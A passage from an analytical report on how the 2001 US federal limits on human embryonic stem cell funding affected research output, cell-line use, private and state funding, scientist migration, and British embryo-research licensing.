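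But American researchers had worked with foreign partners before the rule as well. Thomson's 1998 article had an Israeli co-author, Joseph Itskovitz-Eldor. In Moon and Cho's data, 10 of the 14 American hESC papers from 1998 to 2001 involved foreign partners, and the proportion then fell to about 40 percent. Both American derivation papers from the first period were international, as were four of the five from 2002 to 2005. A young field with a few expert laboratories scattered around the world would probably have been international under any policy. Foreign partnerships helped Americans stay in the field, but there is little sign that the policy caused many new ones.

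It is also hard to tell from co-authorship where the experiments took place. If an American sent an idea to Haifa and an Israeli laboratory did the work, part of the research moved abroad without any scientist moving. Americans in that position might have become junior partners on foreign-led papers. Counting every paper with an American author as American includes such papers, but it reduced the early shortfall by only 7 points, so most of the missing American papers did not reappear as foreign papers with American help.

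### Whether foreign research gained

Purely foreign papers could still have replaced the missing ones. Furman and colleagues estimate that hESC research grew by 7 percent relative to RNAi in 2002 and 2003. They describe this as a worldwide figure, but their model has a separate term for the additional change in American papers, so the 7 percent strictly measures the change in foreign ones. The corresponding increase for 2004 to 2007 was 28 percent. Neither increase is statistically significant.

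This result does not rule out gains by foreign laboratories. Suppose American and foreign output would have been equal without the policy, as they roughly were from 1998 to 2000. The estimated ratio of American to foreign output for 2002 and 2003 was 0.41. If foreign research did not respond at all, the general term would be 1, and American output would have fallen 59 percent with none of the work moving abroad. If all the lost work moved abroad, the term would be about 1.42, with American output down 42 percent and foreign output up 42 percent. The confidence interval includes both cases.

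Whether foreign hESC research was above or below expectations depends on the comparison field. In 2002 and 2003, it was 15 percent below the level expected from other stem cell research, but 92 percent above the level expected from neighboring articles in the same journals. The second figure mostly reflects that hESC research was more fashionable than ordinary science. The data can support a claim that American research fell behind foreign research, but they can't provide a leakage rate.

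Vakili and colleagues quote Dominique McMahon, who interviewed people working in regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil. Several told her that American reluctance made the field a strategic one to enter. Yet China's share of hESC research was only about half its share of RNAi research. Levine's citation-based count showed China doing unusually well in both fields, which he attributed to its growing economy and investment in science.

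Israel and Singapore fit the idea better, since their shares of hESC-related research were 6.5 and 8.8 times their shares of biomedical research overall. But both had experts in the field before 2001, and four of the 16 core papers had Israeli scientists as corresponding authors. Both governments also supported the research, so the American limits were at most one reason for their success.

Later researchers have looked at commercial results. *Freeze! You Are Under a Ban* (FatStarfish, 2023), an undergraduate thesis written under a pen name, repeated the comparison with RNAi using patents and found a significant American decline. *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014) examined companies developing treatments made from living cells. American companies started 26 projects in 2002 and 10 in 2005, while foreign companies started 5 and 24. The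 total changed little, from 31 to 34, which is consistent with relocation.

Several facts count against that interpretation. Huang and Jong picked out two years, and American companies were ahead again by 2006. Their data cover all cell therapies, including many that use a patient's own cells, which the federal rule did not restrict. American projects that began in 2001 to 2003 also failed more often than foreign ones (92 percent against 85 percent). This looks more like lost work than relocated work, although the samples are small.

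Relocation also doesn't easily explain what happened after President Obama lifted the limits in 2009. If foreign companies had grown mainly because of the limits, their lead should have shrunk afterward. Medical Xpress (2019), in an article about Jong's research, reported that American projects quickly increased after 2009. But in Huang and Jong's earlier data, American companies started about 21 projects a year from 2004 to 2008 and only 17 a year from 2009 to 2011, while foreign companies went from 21 a year to 26.

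## How American laboratories replaced federal money and materials

American biologists who wanted to study newer cell lines needed more than a private or state sponsor, because most university laboratories also had federal grants. Furman and colleagues report that scientists who worked on both approved and unapproved lines had to run two physically and organizationally separate laboratories.

The separation kept federal money out of work that the policy excluded. Growing an unapproved line in an incubator bought with a federal grant would have been a small federal subsidy, so the biologist needed a second incubator even if the first was idle. She also needed staff she could pay from the private gift, and separate accounts for the two kinds of spending. Much of this was a fixed cost. A second microscope costs the same however many experiments a laboratory runs with it, so the rule was hardest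 on small programs.

### Private money and the Harvard example

Harvard began raising money from private donors soon after Bush's announcement, often for research on a particular disease such as diabetes. By April 2004, Douglas Melton's laboratory there was distributing new lines it had derived with private funds. Harvard founded the Harvard Stem Cell Institute the same year, bringing together researchers and doctors from the university and its affiliated hospitals.

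Harvard's institute began paying out nearly $1.8 million in research grants in 2005. It had received about $50 million from donors by 2006 and distributed $15.6 million in 2009, including part of a five-year, $25 million grant from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. The NIH spent $24 million on hESC research nationwide in fiscal 2004. Some of Harvard's money may have gone to research on other kinds of stem cells, but these were still large sums for one university. Several professors kept a separate laboratory for their hESC work.

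Cornell, Johns Hopkins, Stanford, UCLA and the Sloan-Kettering cancer center each attracted private pledges of more than $10 million. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for hESC research roughly equaled public funding in the years after 2001. Their loose estimate is based on publicized pledges and spending by companies like Geron, which continued to support Thomson's work in Wisconsin. Universities usually spend a pledge over several years, so actual private spending in the early years may have been much lower.

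### State programs

In November 2004, California voters approved the largest replacement for federal money, Proposition 71, which authorized $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research. Spread over a decade, that would be $300 million a year, more than three times what the NIH spent on hESC research in fiscal 2008, although California's money could also go to research on other stem cells. The state created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to distribute the money. In 2020, eleven years after President Obama lifted the federal limits that had prompted the program, voters approved another $5.5 billion through Proposition 14.

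Vakili and colleagues date the start of state funding to 2005 or 2006 in California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey, and to 2007 or 2008 in Maryland and New York. They cite $250 million in state money for hESC research in 2007 alone. But Furman and colleagues note that states had awarded only a limited fraction of their approved money as research grants by then, so the $250 million probably overstates what laboratories had to spend.

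The number of hESC papers followed similar trends until about 2007 in states that funded the research early, later or never. It then rose sharply in the early funders and fell in the states that never funded it. The later funders fell behind at first and recovered once their programs started. California ended up with 30 percent of American hESC publications and Massachusetts with 12 percent.

State funding probably increased research in the states that offered it. States with strong laboratories were more likely to offer it, but that doesn't easily explain why the trends split only after the money arrived. How much the funding added nationally is less clear, because some of the gain may have been drawn from states without programs. Wilson found that kind of displacement with state tax credits for company research.

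### What started the recovery

State money and the Harvard institute's grants came too late to start the national recovery. American output began to recover in 2004, and many of that year's papers came from work begun in 2003. New Jersey became the first state to pay out research grants in December 2005, and CIRM began funding research in 2006. State programs may well have helped sustain American output later, particularly after 2007.

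Early private gifts are one possibility. Another is that biologists were adjusting to the federal rule. Federal money became available only in 2002, and laboratories then needed time to win grants, obtain approved lines and learn to grow them. They also knew by then what the government would fund, which had been unclear for most of 2001.

The second explanation fits the evidence on how laboratories paid for their work. Löser, Schirm and colleagues (2010), in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research*, examined 989 papers published through 2008. About 70 percent of the American studies that used either of the two most popular approved lines had funding from the NIH or another government source. Many American biologists therefore kept their federal money and accepted the older lines.

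### Whether companies filled the gap

The federal rule did not restrict companies' own spending, so they could in principle have taken over some of the work. Huang and Jong argue that a cut in public research was more likely to make private projects rarer and less successful, because companies take ideas from universities and rely on academic expertise when a project runs into trouble.

Huang and Jong's data on new projects don't clearly support this. American companies started 41 cell therapy projects from 1997 to 2000 (about 10 a year) and 52 from 2001 to 2003 (about 17 a year). Foreign companies went from about 5 a year to 9. The American rate grew somewhat more slowly in percentage terms, but it did not fall when the rule took effect. The fall they emphasize came four years later, in 2005.

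They also report that American universities' share of commercial deals in cell therapy fell from 15.8 percent in 1998–2000 to 10.3 percent in 2001–2003, then recovered to 16.1 percent. The share fell because the total number of deals rose from 63 to 107 between the first two periods, while the number involving American universities hardly changed, from about 10 to 11. American universities missed out on this growth, but foreign universities did not take their place, as they had almost no deals in either period.

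The evidence on failure is a little stronger. Huang and Jong count a project as failed if the company drops it and nobody else licenses it. American projects begun before 2001 failed slightly less often than foreign ones (76 percent against 79 percent), as did those begun in 2004 to 2008 (67 against 75). Those begun in 2001 to 2003 failed noticeably more often, a difference that amounts to about four of the 52 American projects. This difference is statistically significant in the version of Huang and Jong's model that adjusts for the most company and project characteristics, but not at the usual 5 percent level in the simpler versions.

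The company data, which cover all cell therapies, provide little evidence that private research replaced the missing academic work and only weak evidence that the rule damaged private research.

### The old lines that stayed in use

Private and state money allowed laboratories to use new lines, but most continued to use a few old ones. Scott, McCormick and Owen-Smith (2009), in *Use of hESC lines*, tracked shipments from the main American suppliers through 2008. The national stem cell bank and WiCell, the Wisconsin institute that distributes Thomson's lines, filled 1,217 requests for federally approved lines. Of these, 941 (77 percent) were for H1 and H9, which Thomson derived in 1998. Harvard filled 946 requests for its first 17 lines, only a quarter of them for the two most requested lines. Many of Harvard's shipments went abroad.

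*Use of hESC lines* describes demand for H1 and H9 as nearly a monopoly, citing an index on which the approved lines score 0.968 and a pure monopoly scores 1. This exaggerates the concentration, because 17 lines in equal demand would still score 0.83 by the same calculation. Requests for the approved lines were about as concentrated as if scientists had divided them equally among three lines, compared with 13 for the Harvard lines.

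Published research was also concentrated on a few cell lines, though estimates of how much differ. *Use of hESC lines* found H9 in 83 percent of 534 papers and H1 in 61 percent, while the two most requested Harvard lines each appeared in just under 3 percent. Löser and colleagues found H9 in only 37 percent of papers worldwide and H1 in 31 percent. Among American papers, they found H9 in 53 percent and H1 in 47 percent. Their count is probably better, since they searched more widely and explained how they chose the papers.

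*Use of hESC lines* treats this concentration as a legacy of the Bush policy. Some other scientists agreed, including Mahendra Rao of the biotechnology company Invitrogen, who said that better new lines "were essentially frozen out" (Akst, *Two stem cell lines lead studies*). But Xiangru Xu, a molecular biologist at Yale, gave a reason unrelated to federal rules, which was that anyone who chose a less familiar line had to spend time and money establishing its basic properties.

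If the American rule were the main cause, scientists in permissive countries should have relied less on Thomson's lines. Löser and colleagues calculated the percentage of each country's hESC papers that used at least one line from WiCell. The policy labels below come from Vakili and colleagues.

| Country | Policy | Papers using a WiCell line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Constrained | 100 |
| Canada | Flexible | 90 |
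| United States | Federal limits | 75 |
| United Kingdom | Flexible | 75 |
| Israel | Flexible | 65 |
| China | Flexible | 47 |
| Singapore | Flexible | 40 |
| Japan | Constrained | 17 |
| Sweden | Flexible | 5 |
| South Korea | Flexible | 3 |
| Australia | Flexible | 2 |

Permissive countries appear at both ends of the table. Sweden, South Korea and Australia had their own cell lines early, while British and Canadian scientists needed cells before domestic lines were available. Only 11 percent of British papers and 20 percent of Canadian papers had American partners, so collaboration with Americans doesn't explain the figures for those two countries.

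Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues (2013), in *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines*, tried to reproduce this concentration in a simulation that included no policy. Each new study uses two lines. Each choice has a 15 percent chance of being a newly derived line. Otherwise, the study picks an existing line with a probability proportional to the number of earlier studies that used it. Popular lines therefore become more popular, and the earliest have a large advantage. The simulated pattern closely matched the one in 2,338 real papers.

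This shows that the concentration could have arisen without the Bush policy. It doesn't show that the policy had no effect, and Schuldt and colleagues don't claim it does. They chose the 15 percent figure to fit the data, so the close match is less impressive. Their model also suggests how the policy could have had a lasting effect. If early popularity makes a line more popular later, then denying federal money to newer lines for eight years would have protected the old lines' lead even after the rule ended.

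California offers a better test, because CIRM was free to fund work on newer lines. Schuldt and colleagues found 185 hESC studies with CIRM money published from 2008 to 2011. Of these, 143 (77 percent) used only lines that the NIH had approved under Bush, and 14 (8 percent) used none of them. Many of the studies also had NIH grants, which might have tied them to the old lines. But even among the 75 without NIH money, two thirds used only the old lines and 16 percent used none of them. That 16 percent is twice the share for all CIRM studies, so federal funding may have discouraged some use of newer lines, but familiarity with the old lines seems to have mattered more.

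California's program therefore replaced federal money far more than it replaced federally approved materials. Relying on the old lines limited the genetic diversity of the research, because those lines represented a narrow range of human variation. It also helped laboratories compare their results, because they were using the same well-understood cells.

### Whether the limits hastened iPS cells

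Because iPS cells come from reprogrammed adult cells, they offered a way to avoid the dispute over embryos. The President's Council on Bioethics called them "ethically unproblematic." Aalto-Setälä, Conklin and Lo (2009) report in *Obtaining Consent for Future Research with Induced Pluripotent Cells* that federal grants for the work carried no special restrictions.

Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University reported a method for making iPS cells from mouse cells in 2006 and from human cells in 2007, when Thomson's group in Wisconsin also reported human iPS cells. Some supporters of the Bush policy saw the discovery as a vindication, arguing that the government had encouraged scientists to find a better route by closing one off. The main problem with this argument is that a rule about American grants gave a laboratory in Kyoto no direct reason to look for an alternative. Japan's own restrictions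 might have given Yamanaka one, but that would be evidence about Japanese policy.

The American limits could more plausibly have sped up the adoption of iPS cells once they existed. In *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick suggest that the desire to work without restrictions may have helped the method develop quickly. In *Democracy Derived?*, Scott, McCormick and colleagues (2011) found that publications using iPS cells accumulated much faster in the first three years than those using hESCs had. They attribute part of the difference to policy. But iPS cells are also easier to derive, and the scientists who took them up in 2008 already knew how to grow human pluripotent cells.

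Owen-Smith and colleagues point out that the method for making iPS cells relied on skills and protocols developed for embryonic cells, which makes it doubtful that less hESC research would have produced iPS cells sooner. They were arguing for more federal funding, but the publication record supports them on this point. Scott and colleagues found that 100 of the 161 iPS papers published in 2010 (62 percent) also used embryonic lines, up from 3 of 15 in 2008. Löser and colleagues counted iPS papers that used either hESCs or material taken from them, and found 14 of 16 in 2008 and 47 of 66 in the first nine months of 2009. The share rose in the first count and fell in the second, but in both, most of the recent iPS papers also used embryonic cells or material.

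Laboratories needed embryonic cells as a standard of comparison. One scientist told Scott and colleagues that the H9 line was "needed for a positive control." Most of the scientists who took up iPS cells were already in hESC research. Among senior authors who published with iPS cells in 2008 and 2009, 55 had used both kinds of cell and 14 had used iPS cells alone. In those years, iPS cells did more to extend hESC research than to replace it, and they arrived too late to explain the recovery that began in 2004.

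### Who could not substitute

Universities without wealthy donors had trouble paying for a second laboratory, which may be why their output recovered less than that of the top 25. Scientists in states without funding programs also had fewer places to apply. Even those who found other money could lose federal funding. One researcher told Scott and colleagues that the team "had to give up NIH funding to work on the cell lines."

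Private derivation also carried the risk that a line would later fail federal ethical review, which became clear only after the limits ended. In 2009 the NIH began reviewing lines under new ethical standards, including lines derived years earlier. In 2010 it rejected 47 lines from a private fertility clinic, although 42 of them carried mutations for diseases such as cystic fibrosis and Huntington's and could have helped scientists study those diseases. H9 itself almost failed the review, but scientists found consent forms that donors had signed at an Israeli clinic more than a decade before.

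In December 2009, the NIH also restricted federal funding for 27 of the Harvard lines to research on type 1 diabetes, because the donors' consent forms mentioned that disease. One of the 27 was HUES9, which many neuroscientists preferred because it turns readily into nerve cells. Owen-Smith and colleagues interviewed a junior researcher who had built her early career on HUES9 with money from CIRM. She had celebrated Obama's order, expecting to continue the work with her laboratory's federal grants. After the ruling, she told her boss that she would not put that much into another line, and she was considering leaving the field.

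## Whether stem cell scientists moved

American biologists who couldn't replace federal money or approved cell lines could take jobs elsewhere. From 2001 on, supporters of the research warned of a brain drain, and they treated job offers, survey answers and a few famous departures as equivalent evidence of it. But a scientist can get an offer without wanting it, want to move but stay, or move for reasons unrelated to the policy. Only a move abroad that the policy caused counts toward the leakage rate.

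### Offers and intentions

Most of the evidence on offers and intentions comes from two surveys by Aaron Levine, described in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006). In fall 2005 he contacted 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes and got 365 usable responses. In January 2006 he put similar questions to 3,751 biochemists and physiologists who did not work with stem cells and got 1,029. Only about a third of the stem cell group had worked with human embryonic stem cells, though 73 percent either had or expected to.

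Levine's *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006) compared job offers to stem cell scientists with offers to scientists in other fields. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the main results, which are for principal investigators, who run laboratories. Stem cell investigators were 1.6 times as likely as those in other fields to have received an offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12 percent had offers from both inside and outside the country, 7.5 times the share in other fields.

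Given the size of the surveys, these figures imply that only about 25 stem cell scientists and 14 others had both kinds of offer. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratio is unreliable. Levine wrote that "too few international offers were reported to draw firm conclusions," a caveat that BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* also reported.

The offers also have explanations other than American policy. Universities everywhere wanted people in a fashionable field. And 35 percent of the stem cell investigators were foreign-born, compared with 20 percent of the others, so more of them might have drawn offers from their home countries. On the other hand, Levine surveyed only scientists still in the United States in 2005, so he missed anyone who had already left.

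His other results show what scientists said they wanted:

| Survey result | Stem cell scientists (%) | Other biomedical scientists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigators likely to leave their institution within three to four years | 34 | 21 |
| Postdocs and graduate students likely to leave | 73 | 79 |
| Postdocs and graduate students who would prefer to go abroad if they moved | 21 | 7 |
| Share of job offers that came from California | 34 | 11 |

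Levine thinks junior scientists' preference for going abroad probably reflects the larger number of foreigners in the field. For principal investigators, he could relate the answers to the rules where they worked. In states that restricted embryo research or cloning beyond the federal limits, stem cell investigators rated their chance of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale than the separate effects of their field and their state would predict.

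Once Levine took this into account, stem cell investigators elsewhere were not significantly more inclined to leave than other biomedical scientists, although the federal limits applied to them too. This suggests that by 2005 restrictive state laws were making scientists more inclined to leave than the federal limits were. But his model explains only a modest part of the variation. He also asked about leaving an institution, which usually doesn't mean leaving the country.

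Levine also studied where scientists would like to work, in a conference paper, *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences* (2007), and later in *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012). For the conference paper, he compared the favorite states of 250 scientists who used or expected to use hESCs with those of 983 scientists in other fields, excluding the state where each scientist already worked. The five states with permissive policies accounted for 66 percent of the hESC scientists' choices and 32 percent of the other scientists' choices.

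California accounts for much of that difference, but the pattern held when Levine excluded it and when he adjusted for the amount of NIH money each state received. Scientists who knew about California's support for the research were 35 percentage points more likely to list the state among their top three, though some may have known about it because they already wanted to live there. Only 20 percent of stem cell scientists knew about Connecticut's commitment of $100 million over ten years.

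*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) extended the question to other countries and again found that permissive policies predicted scientists' preferences. But China appealed to American scientists across biomedical fields, mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora, and embryo policy can't explain its appeal to scientists in unrestricted fields. Singapore appealed more specifically to stem cell scientists, so it is more likely than China to have gained from looser rules.

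### Who actually moved

Verginer and Riccaboni (2021), in *Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences*, tracked the moves of scientists in the United States from 1998 to 2008 using the addresses on their papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical publications. They counted a move if a scientist's address changed from one city to another between the two years before a given year and the two years after.

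A person counted as an hESC researcher if the title or abstract of one of their papers mentioned both stem cells and human embryos. The main comparison group had never mentioned stem cells or worked with anyone who had. This search is crude because it would also catch a stem cell paper that used human embryonic kidney cells, a common laboratory tool. Such errors would tend to hide any effect of the policy.

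The hESC researchers were no more mobile than other scientists. Around a typical year, 22 percent of them changed cities, compared with 24 percent of scientists outside the stem cell field. The hESC researchers were a few years further into their careers, when people move less. The comparison is therefore inexact, but it shows no sign of the restlessness that Levine's investigators reported.

Until 2002, hESC researchers who moved were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists who moved. The share of hESC movers going abroad rose in 2003 and quickly fell again. The rise is statistically significant at the 5 percent level compared with other stem cell researchers, but not compared with life scientists generally.

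Even the significant result is weak evidence that scientists responded to Bush's policy. Verginer and Riccaboni estimated a separate effect for each of ten years, and with ten tests there is roughly a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The same comparison has an equally significant gap in the other direction in 1999, two years before the policy existed. Verginer and Riccaboni conclude that their data do not support the idea that hESC researchers left the country after 2001.

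California's effect is easier to see. Of the hESC researchers who moved from a city outside California, about 5 percent went to California in 2003 and 12 percent in 2006, after voters had approved the state's stem cell program. The figure then fell to about 7 percent, which was normal for life scientists. hESC researchers who moved in 2006 were also less likely to go abroad than other life scientists who moved. Verginer and Riccaboni argue that California and other supportive states averted an exodus. Those states may have kept some people, but apart from the blip in 2003, there had been no sign of an exodus in the three years before California's vote.

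Verginer and Riccaboni consider the effect on scientists' moves minor but noticeable. They put more weight on the research itself shifting toward supportive states. In the 2000s, 43 percent of hESC researchers worked in states that had declared support for the research, compared with 32 percent of other life scientists. Their estimates imply that a state had about 80 percent more hESC researchers after it became supportive, holding the size of its scientific workforce constant.

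That figure probably greatly overstates the policies' effect. The field was growing nationwide, and the equation they give for this estimate does not adjust for the year, so the estimate may include growth that would have happened anyway. They also found that hESC researchers who moved were no more likely than other scientists who moved to choose supportive states. Much of the concentration therefore probably came from scientists who were already in places like California and Massachusetts and started working with the cells there.

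### Why some scientists left

Roger Pedersen, an embryologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), became the best-known example of the brain drain. He announced in July 2001, about three weeks before Bush's speech, that he was moving to Cambridge. The August rule came too late to have caused his decision, which was probably a response to the uncertainty that preceded the rule.

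Pedersen told Vaughan, who worked for Stanford's stem cell institute, that he had applied for an NIH grant under the Clinton guidelines, and that early in 2001 the NIH phoned to say it was terminating his application (Vaughan 2012). All his stem cell funding at the time came from a University of California grant that matched a contribution from Geron, and he worried that the company would lose interest.

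Private money did not fully protect his work either. The NIH paid part of UCSF's overhead, and neither he nor the university could tell whether privately funded embryo research therefore had to take place off campus. In April he suspended his work on deriving new lines there, according to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001).

Britain also recruited him. He spent part of the fall of 2000 at Cambridge, where he followed Parliament's debate on loosening Britain's embryo research rules, and the head of the clinical school suggested he move there. The Medical Research Council, a public funder, quickly arranged a grant through a scheme that offered up to £1 million without a detailed proposal. A clear federal rule or a second American sponsor might have kept him in San Francisco, though even the Clinton guidelines would not have allowed federal money for deriving stem cell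 lines.

Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, a married couple who left the National Cancer Institute in Maryland for Singapore in 2006, are a much weaker example. Time's *Stem Cell Central* included them among recruits who could now concentrate on stem cells, but they were cancer geneticists who worked with mice, and the 2001 rule covered only human embryonic cells.

They gave several reasons for leaving. *Science Haven in Singapore* (Arnold, 2006) reports that they blamed politics and budget cuts, and that Copeland stressed the cost of running what he called the biggest mouse colony in the country. A Reuters article summarized in California Stem Cell Report's *Why Whales Migrate* (2006) lists shrinking grants and curbs on outside consulting as well as the limits on stem cell funding. Copeland later told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the institute's bureaucracy was growing and that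 budgets arrived halfway through the year with cuts.

The couple nearly went to Stanford instead. They wrote that they would have come "if the Proposition 71 money were in hand," according to California Healthline's *Scientists Concerned About Delays of Proposition 71 Funds Choose Singapore Lab*. Lawsuits had frozen this state funding for stem cell research. Their laboratory would have cost $1.4 million a year for about a decade.

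In 2011 they returned to the United States to join a hospital research institute in Houston. The institute recruited them through Texas's $3 billion cancer research fund and applied for $15 million to support their work, according to an announcement on Newswise. The announcement doesn't mention the stem cell limits, which President Obama had lifted two years earlier. Research money explains both moves better than embryo policy does.

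Mahendra Rao's move had a clearer link to the policy. He resigned as head of the stem cell group at the National Institute on Aging, a federal laboratory, and said the limits hindered his research, as Pallarito reported in *NIH stem cell chief resigns*. But he stayed in the country and went to Invitrogen, an American company.

### How much one departure matters

A few moves could still do a lot of damage, because the head of a laboratory often brings other people along. The stem cell biologist Sean Morrison said in *Sean Morrison and the Texas brain gain* (Claiborn 2012) that when he left Michigan for Dallas, all his students and postdocs went with him except those already looking for jobs. A well-known scientist also attracts colleagues. In Levine's survey, 37 percent of stem cell investigators said that the network of collaborators would matter most in a decision to move, while only 15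 percent chose state funding. Levine warned that losing one or two investigators could considerably harm a state that has few.

Pedersen had this kind of influence in Cambridge. Within a year, about 25 research groups with £30 million in funding between them had joined a new stem cell consortium there, according to Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002). Cambridge later got a £16.5 million stem cell center with Pedersen as its director, according to Hunter's *UK to open stem cell center*.

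The groups and their grants were already in Britain, so most of this research had not moved from America. Pedersen acknowledged this, saying that "crystals don't form in distilled water." But if he persuaded British biologists to do stem cell research they would otherwise have skipped, Britain may have gained more research from his move than San Francisco lost. That could push the leakage rate above 1 for his laboratory, but it would barely affect the national rate. The same article reported that "no stampede" of Americans had followed him.

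His departure may even have increased research at home. Campaigners for California's stem cell program used it as a warning, and Vaughan says the fear of losing more scientists helped drive the vote.

Most scientists had good reasons to stay. Levine found that tenured investigators and those over 55 were less likely to expect to move. Morrison had a new institute and plenty of money waiting for him, but was still surprised by how hard it was to move an established laboratory. Two deans from the University of California, San Diego, took posts in Singapore in 2006 but kept part-time jobs at home. Levine said in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that "given a choice, most scientists would prefer to stay in the country."

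Singapore had trouble recruiting and keeping scientists despite its loose rules and generous budgets. Proto (2010) reports that its public biomedical laboratories received more than $440,000 per researcher in 2007, but offered contracts of only three to five years and could dismiss researchers who missed their targets. The government had asked Johns Hopkins University to bring 12 senior scientists with international reputations to a new research division in Singapore. In 2006 it decided not to renew the agreement, partly because only one Hopkins faculty member met that standard. Alan Colman, who had helped clone Dolly the sheep, later accepted a post in London and became the third leading stem cell scientist to leave Singapore in six months, according to The Scientist's *Singapore loses star stem cell scientist*.

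A university that loses a leading scientist can hire another. Two years after Pedersen left, UCSF recruited Arnold Kriegstein from Columbia University to direct its stem cell institute. In 2006 it announced the hiring of three young researchers from institutions such as Harvard Medical School and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These hires helped UCSF rebuild at the expense of institutions in New York and Boston, but had little effect on the number of stem cell scientists in the country.

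## Licensing in Britain, prohibition in Germany and procedures taken abroad

American stem cell scientists could usually stay at home because the federal rule withheld only money. Britain and Germany restrict the research itself. A British scientist needs a license to experiment on a human embryo, whoever pays for the work, and a German scientist who derives a stem cell line from one commits a crime. Britain nevertheless attracted stem cell scientists, which suggests that strict rules alone are not enough to drive research abroad.

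### How Britain licenses a project

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has regulated fertility treatment and embryo research in Britain since 1991. Each research license covers a single project and lasts at most three years, according to HFEA's *Embryo research in the UK* (2011). A laboratory licensed to study miscarriage needs a separate license to use embryos for diabetes research.

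The law requires the use of human embryos to be necessary, so applicants have to explain why animal embryos or other cells would not do. The work must also be "necessary or desirable" for a purpose that Parliament has approved. There are now eight such purposes, including treating infertility, understanding miscarriage and developing treatments for serious disease.

According to the HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*, an applicant gets approval from an independent ethics committee, names a person who is legally responsible for the project, and pays a fee of £500 to £750. Outside scientists check whether the project needs human embryos and whether it needs as many as the applicant requests. Inspectors then visit the laboratory, and a committee decides whether to grant the licence. The HFEA aims to finish within four months.

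Donors must consent, and the HFEA's *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022) require the laboratory to tell them beforehand what the research involves. The HFEA also reads the leaflets that laboratories give donors and often asks for changes.

In January 2016, the HFEA applied these tests to a project led by Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London. The project, first licensed in 2005, derived stem cells from embryos, and Niakan now also wanted to edit genes in embryos with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016) record that one reviewer doubted she could get enough embryos at the right stage and would not support the application, and that another suggested silencing the genes with RNA interference instead.

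The committee renewed the license for three years. It decided that doubts about the supply of embryos were not a reason to refuse, and that CRISPR was probably the better tool. It found human embryos necessary because some of the gene products Niakan wanted to study do not occur in mouse embryos at the same stage. But it barred her from starting the new experiments until an ethics committee had approved them.

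In Britain, anyone who creates, keeps or uses a human embryo without a license can go to prison for up to two years. The maximum is ten years for acts that no license can permit, such as keeping an embryo beyond the 14-day limit. A British biologist who fails to get a license therefore can't do the work with private money instead, as an American could after 2001. This gives someone determined to do a forbidden experiment a stronger reason to leave Britain than the American system did, though the British system offers other researchers inexpensive written permission.

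### The 2001 regulations and the stem cell bank

When Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody had isolated human embryonic stem cells. The act allowed embryo research for five purposes, all concerned with reproduction or inherited conditions, so a scientist who wanted to derive a cell line for treating Parkinson's disease could not get a license.

Parliament extended the list of permitted research purposes through a regulation, which is quicker than passing a new act. *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* added research on embryo development and serious disease, and the application of that knowledge. The House of Commons approved the regulations in December 2000 and the House of Lords in January 2001, according to a summary of the same name by DRZE, a German bioethics center.

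The government won over doubters in the Lords by supporting a special committee to examine the subject, according to the debate in UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology*. Britain then withheld approval for research under the new purposes until the committee reported in February 2002.

Britain loosened its rules about six months before Bush's speech, so it can't have been reacting to the American limits. For the first half year after the speech, British scientists were still waiting for the committee. In the fall of 2001, an American could derive new lines at home with private money, while the HFEA could not yet approve British projects under the new purposes.

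The Lords committee also recommended a national bank for the cells. The UK Stem Cell Bank tests lines and distributes them to other laboratories. Laboratories are legally required to deposit every embryonic line derived in Britain with the bank, according to *The Sustainability of the UK Stem Cell Bank (UKSCB)* (Price and Schneider, 2018). A steering committee reviews each request to deposit or withdraw a line. It also oversees British research on established lines, even if the cells came from elsewhere, according to UKRI's *UK Stem Cell Bank*. This oversight is separate from the licenses for embryos.

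Shortly before the UK Stem Cell Bank began distributing lines, it had accepted about 40. Roughly half came from British researchers, 17 from Harvard and three from Australia (Pincock, in *UK stem cell bank to begin distribution*). Harvard kept cells from the lines it deposited and went on shipping those lines itself, so the deposits added to Britain's supply without reducing America's. They do not show that American research moved to Britain.

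The bank also needed continuing public funding. Price and Schneider put the Medical Research Council's contribution at about £180,000 a year for the bank's legal duties and £500,000 for cells pure enough to use in patients. The bank could not easily earn this money because depositors still own the lines. In 2018 it had no funding secured beyond 2020. It is still open and holds more than 180 lines, according to NIBSC, the standards institute that houses it.

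### What Britain gained

Levine's comparison of 16 countries, the source of some of the American figures earlier in this report, also offers the best early evidence on Britain. He compared the 1,112 papers that cited Thomson's article with RNAi papers and with 19,096 papers that cited any of 50 other influential 1998 articles in molecular biology and genetics. A country's share of this last group indicates how much stem cell research one would normally expect from it.

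The table gives the gaps reported in Georgia Tech's *Public Funding Impacts Progress of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. They are percentage points of world output, though the press release calls them percentages. The last column shows whether the country's share of RNAi research was also unusual, which would suggest a cause unrelated to embryo policy.

| Country | hESC-related share minus expected share (points) | RNAi share also unusual? |
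|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.3 | No |
| Israel | +4.6 | No |
| China | +3.2 | Yes, also high |
| Singapore | +2.6 | No |
| Australia | +1.6 | No |
| United States | −10 | No |

Japan and France fell below their expected shares in both fields, and Switzerland did so only in stem cells.

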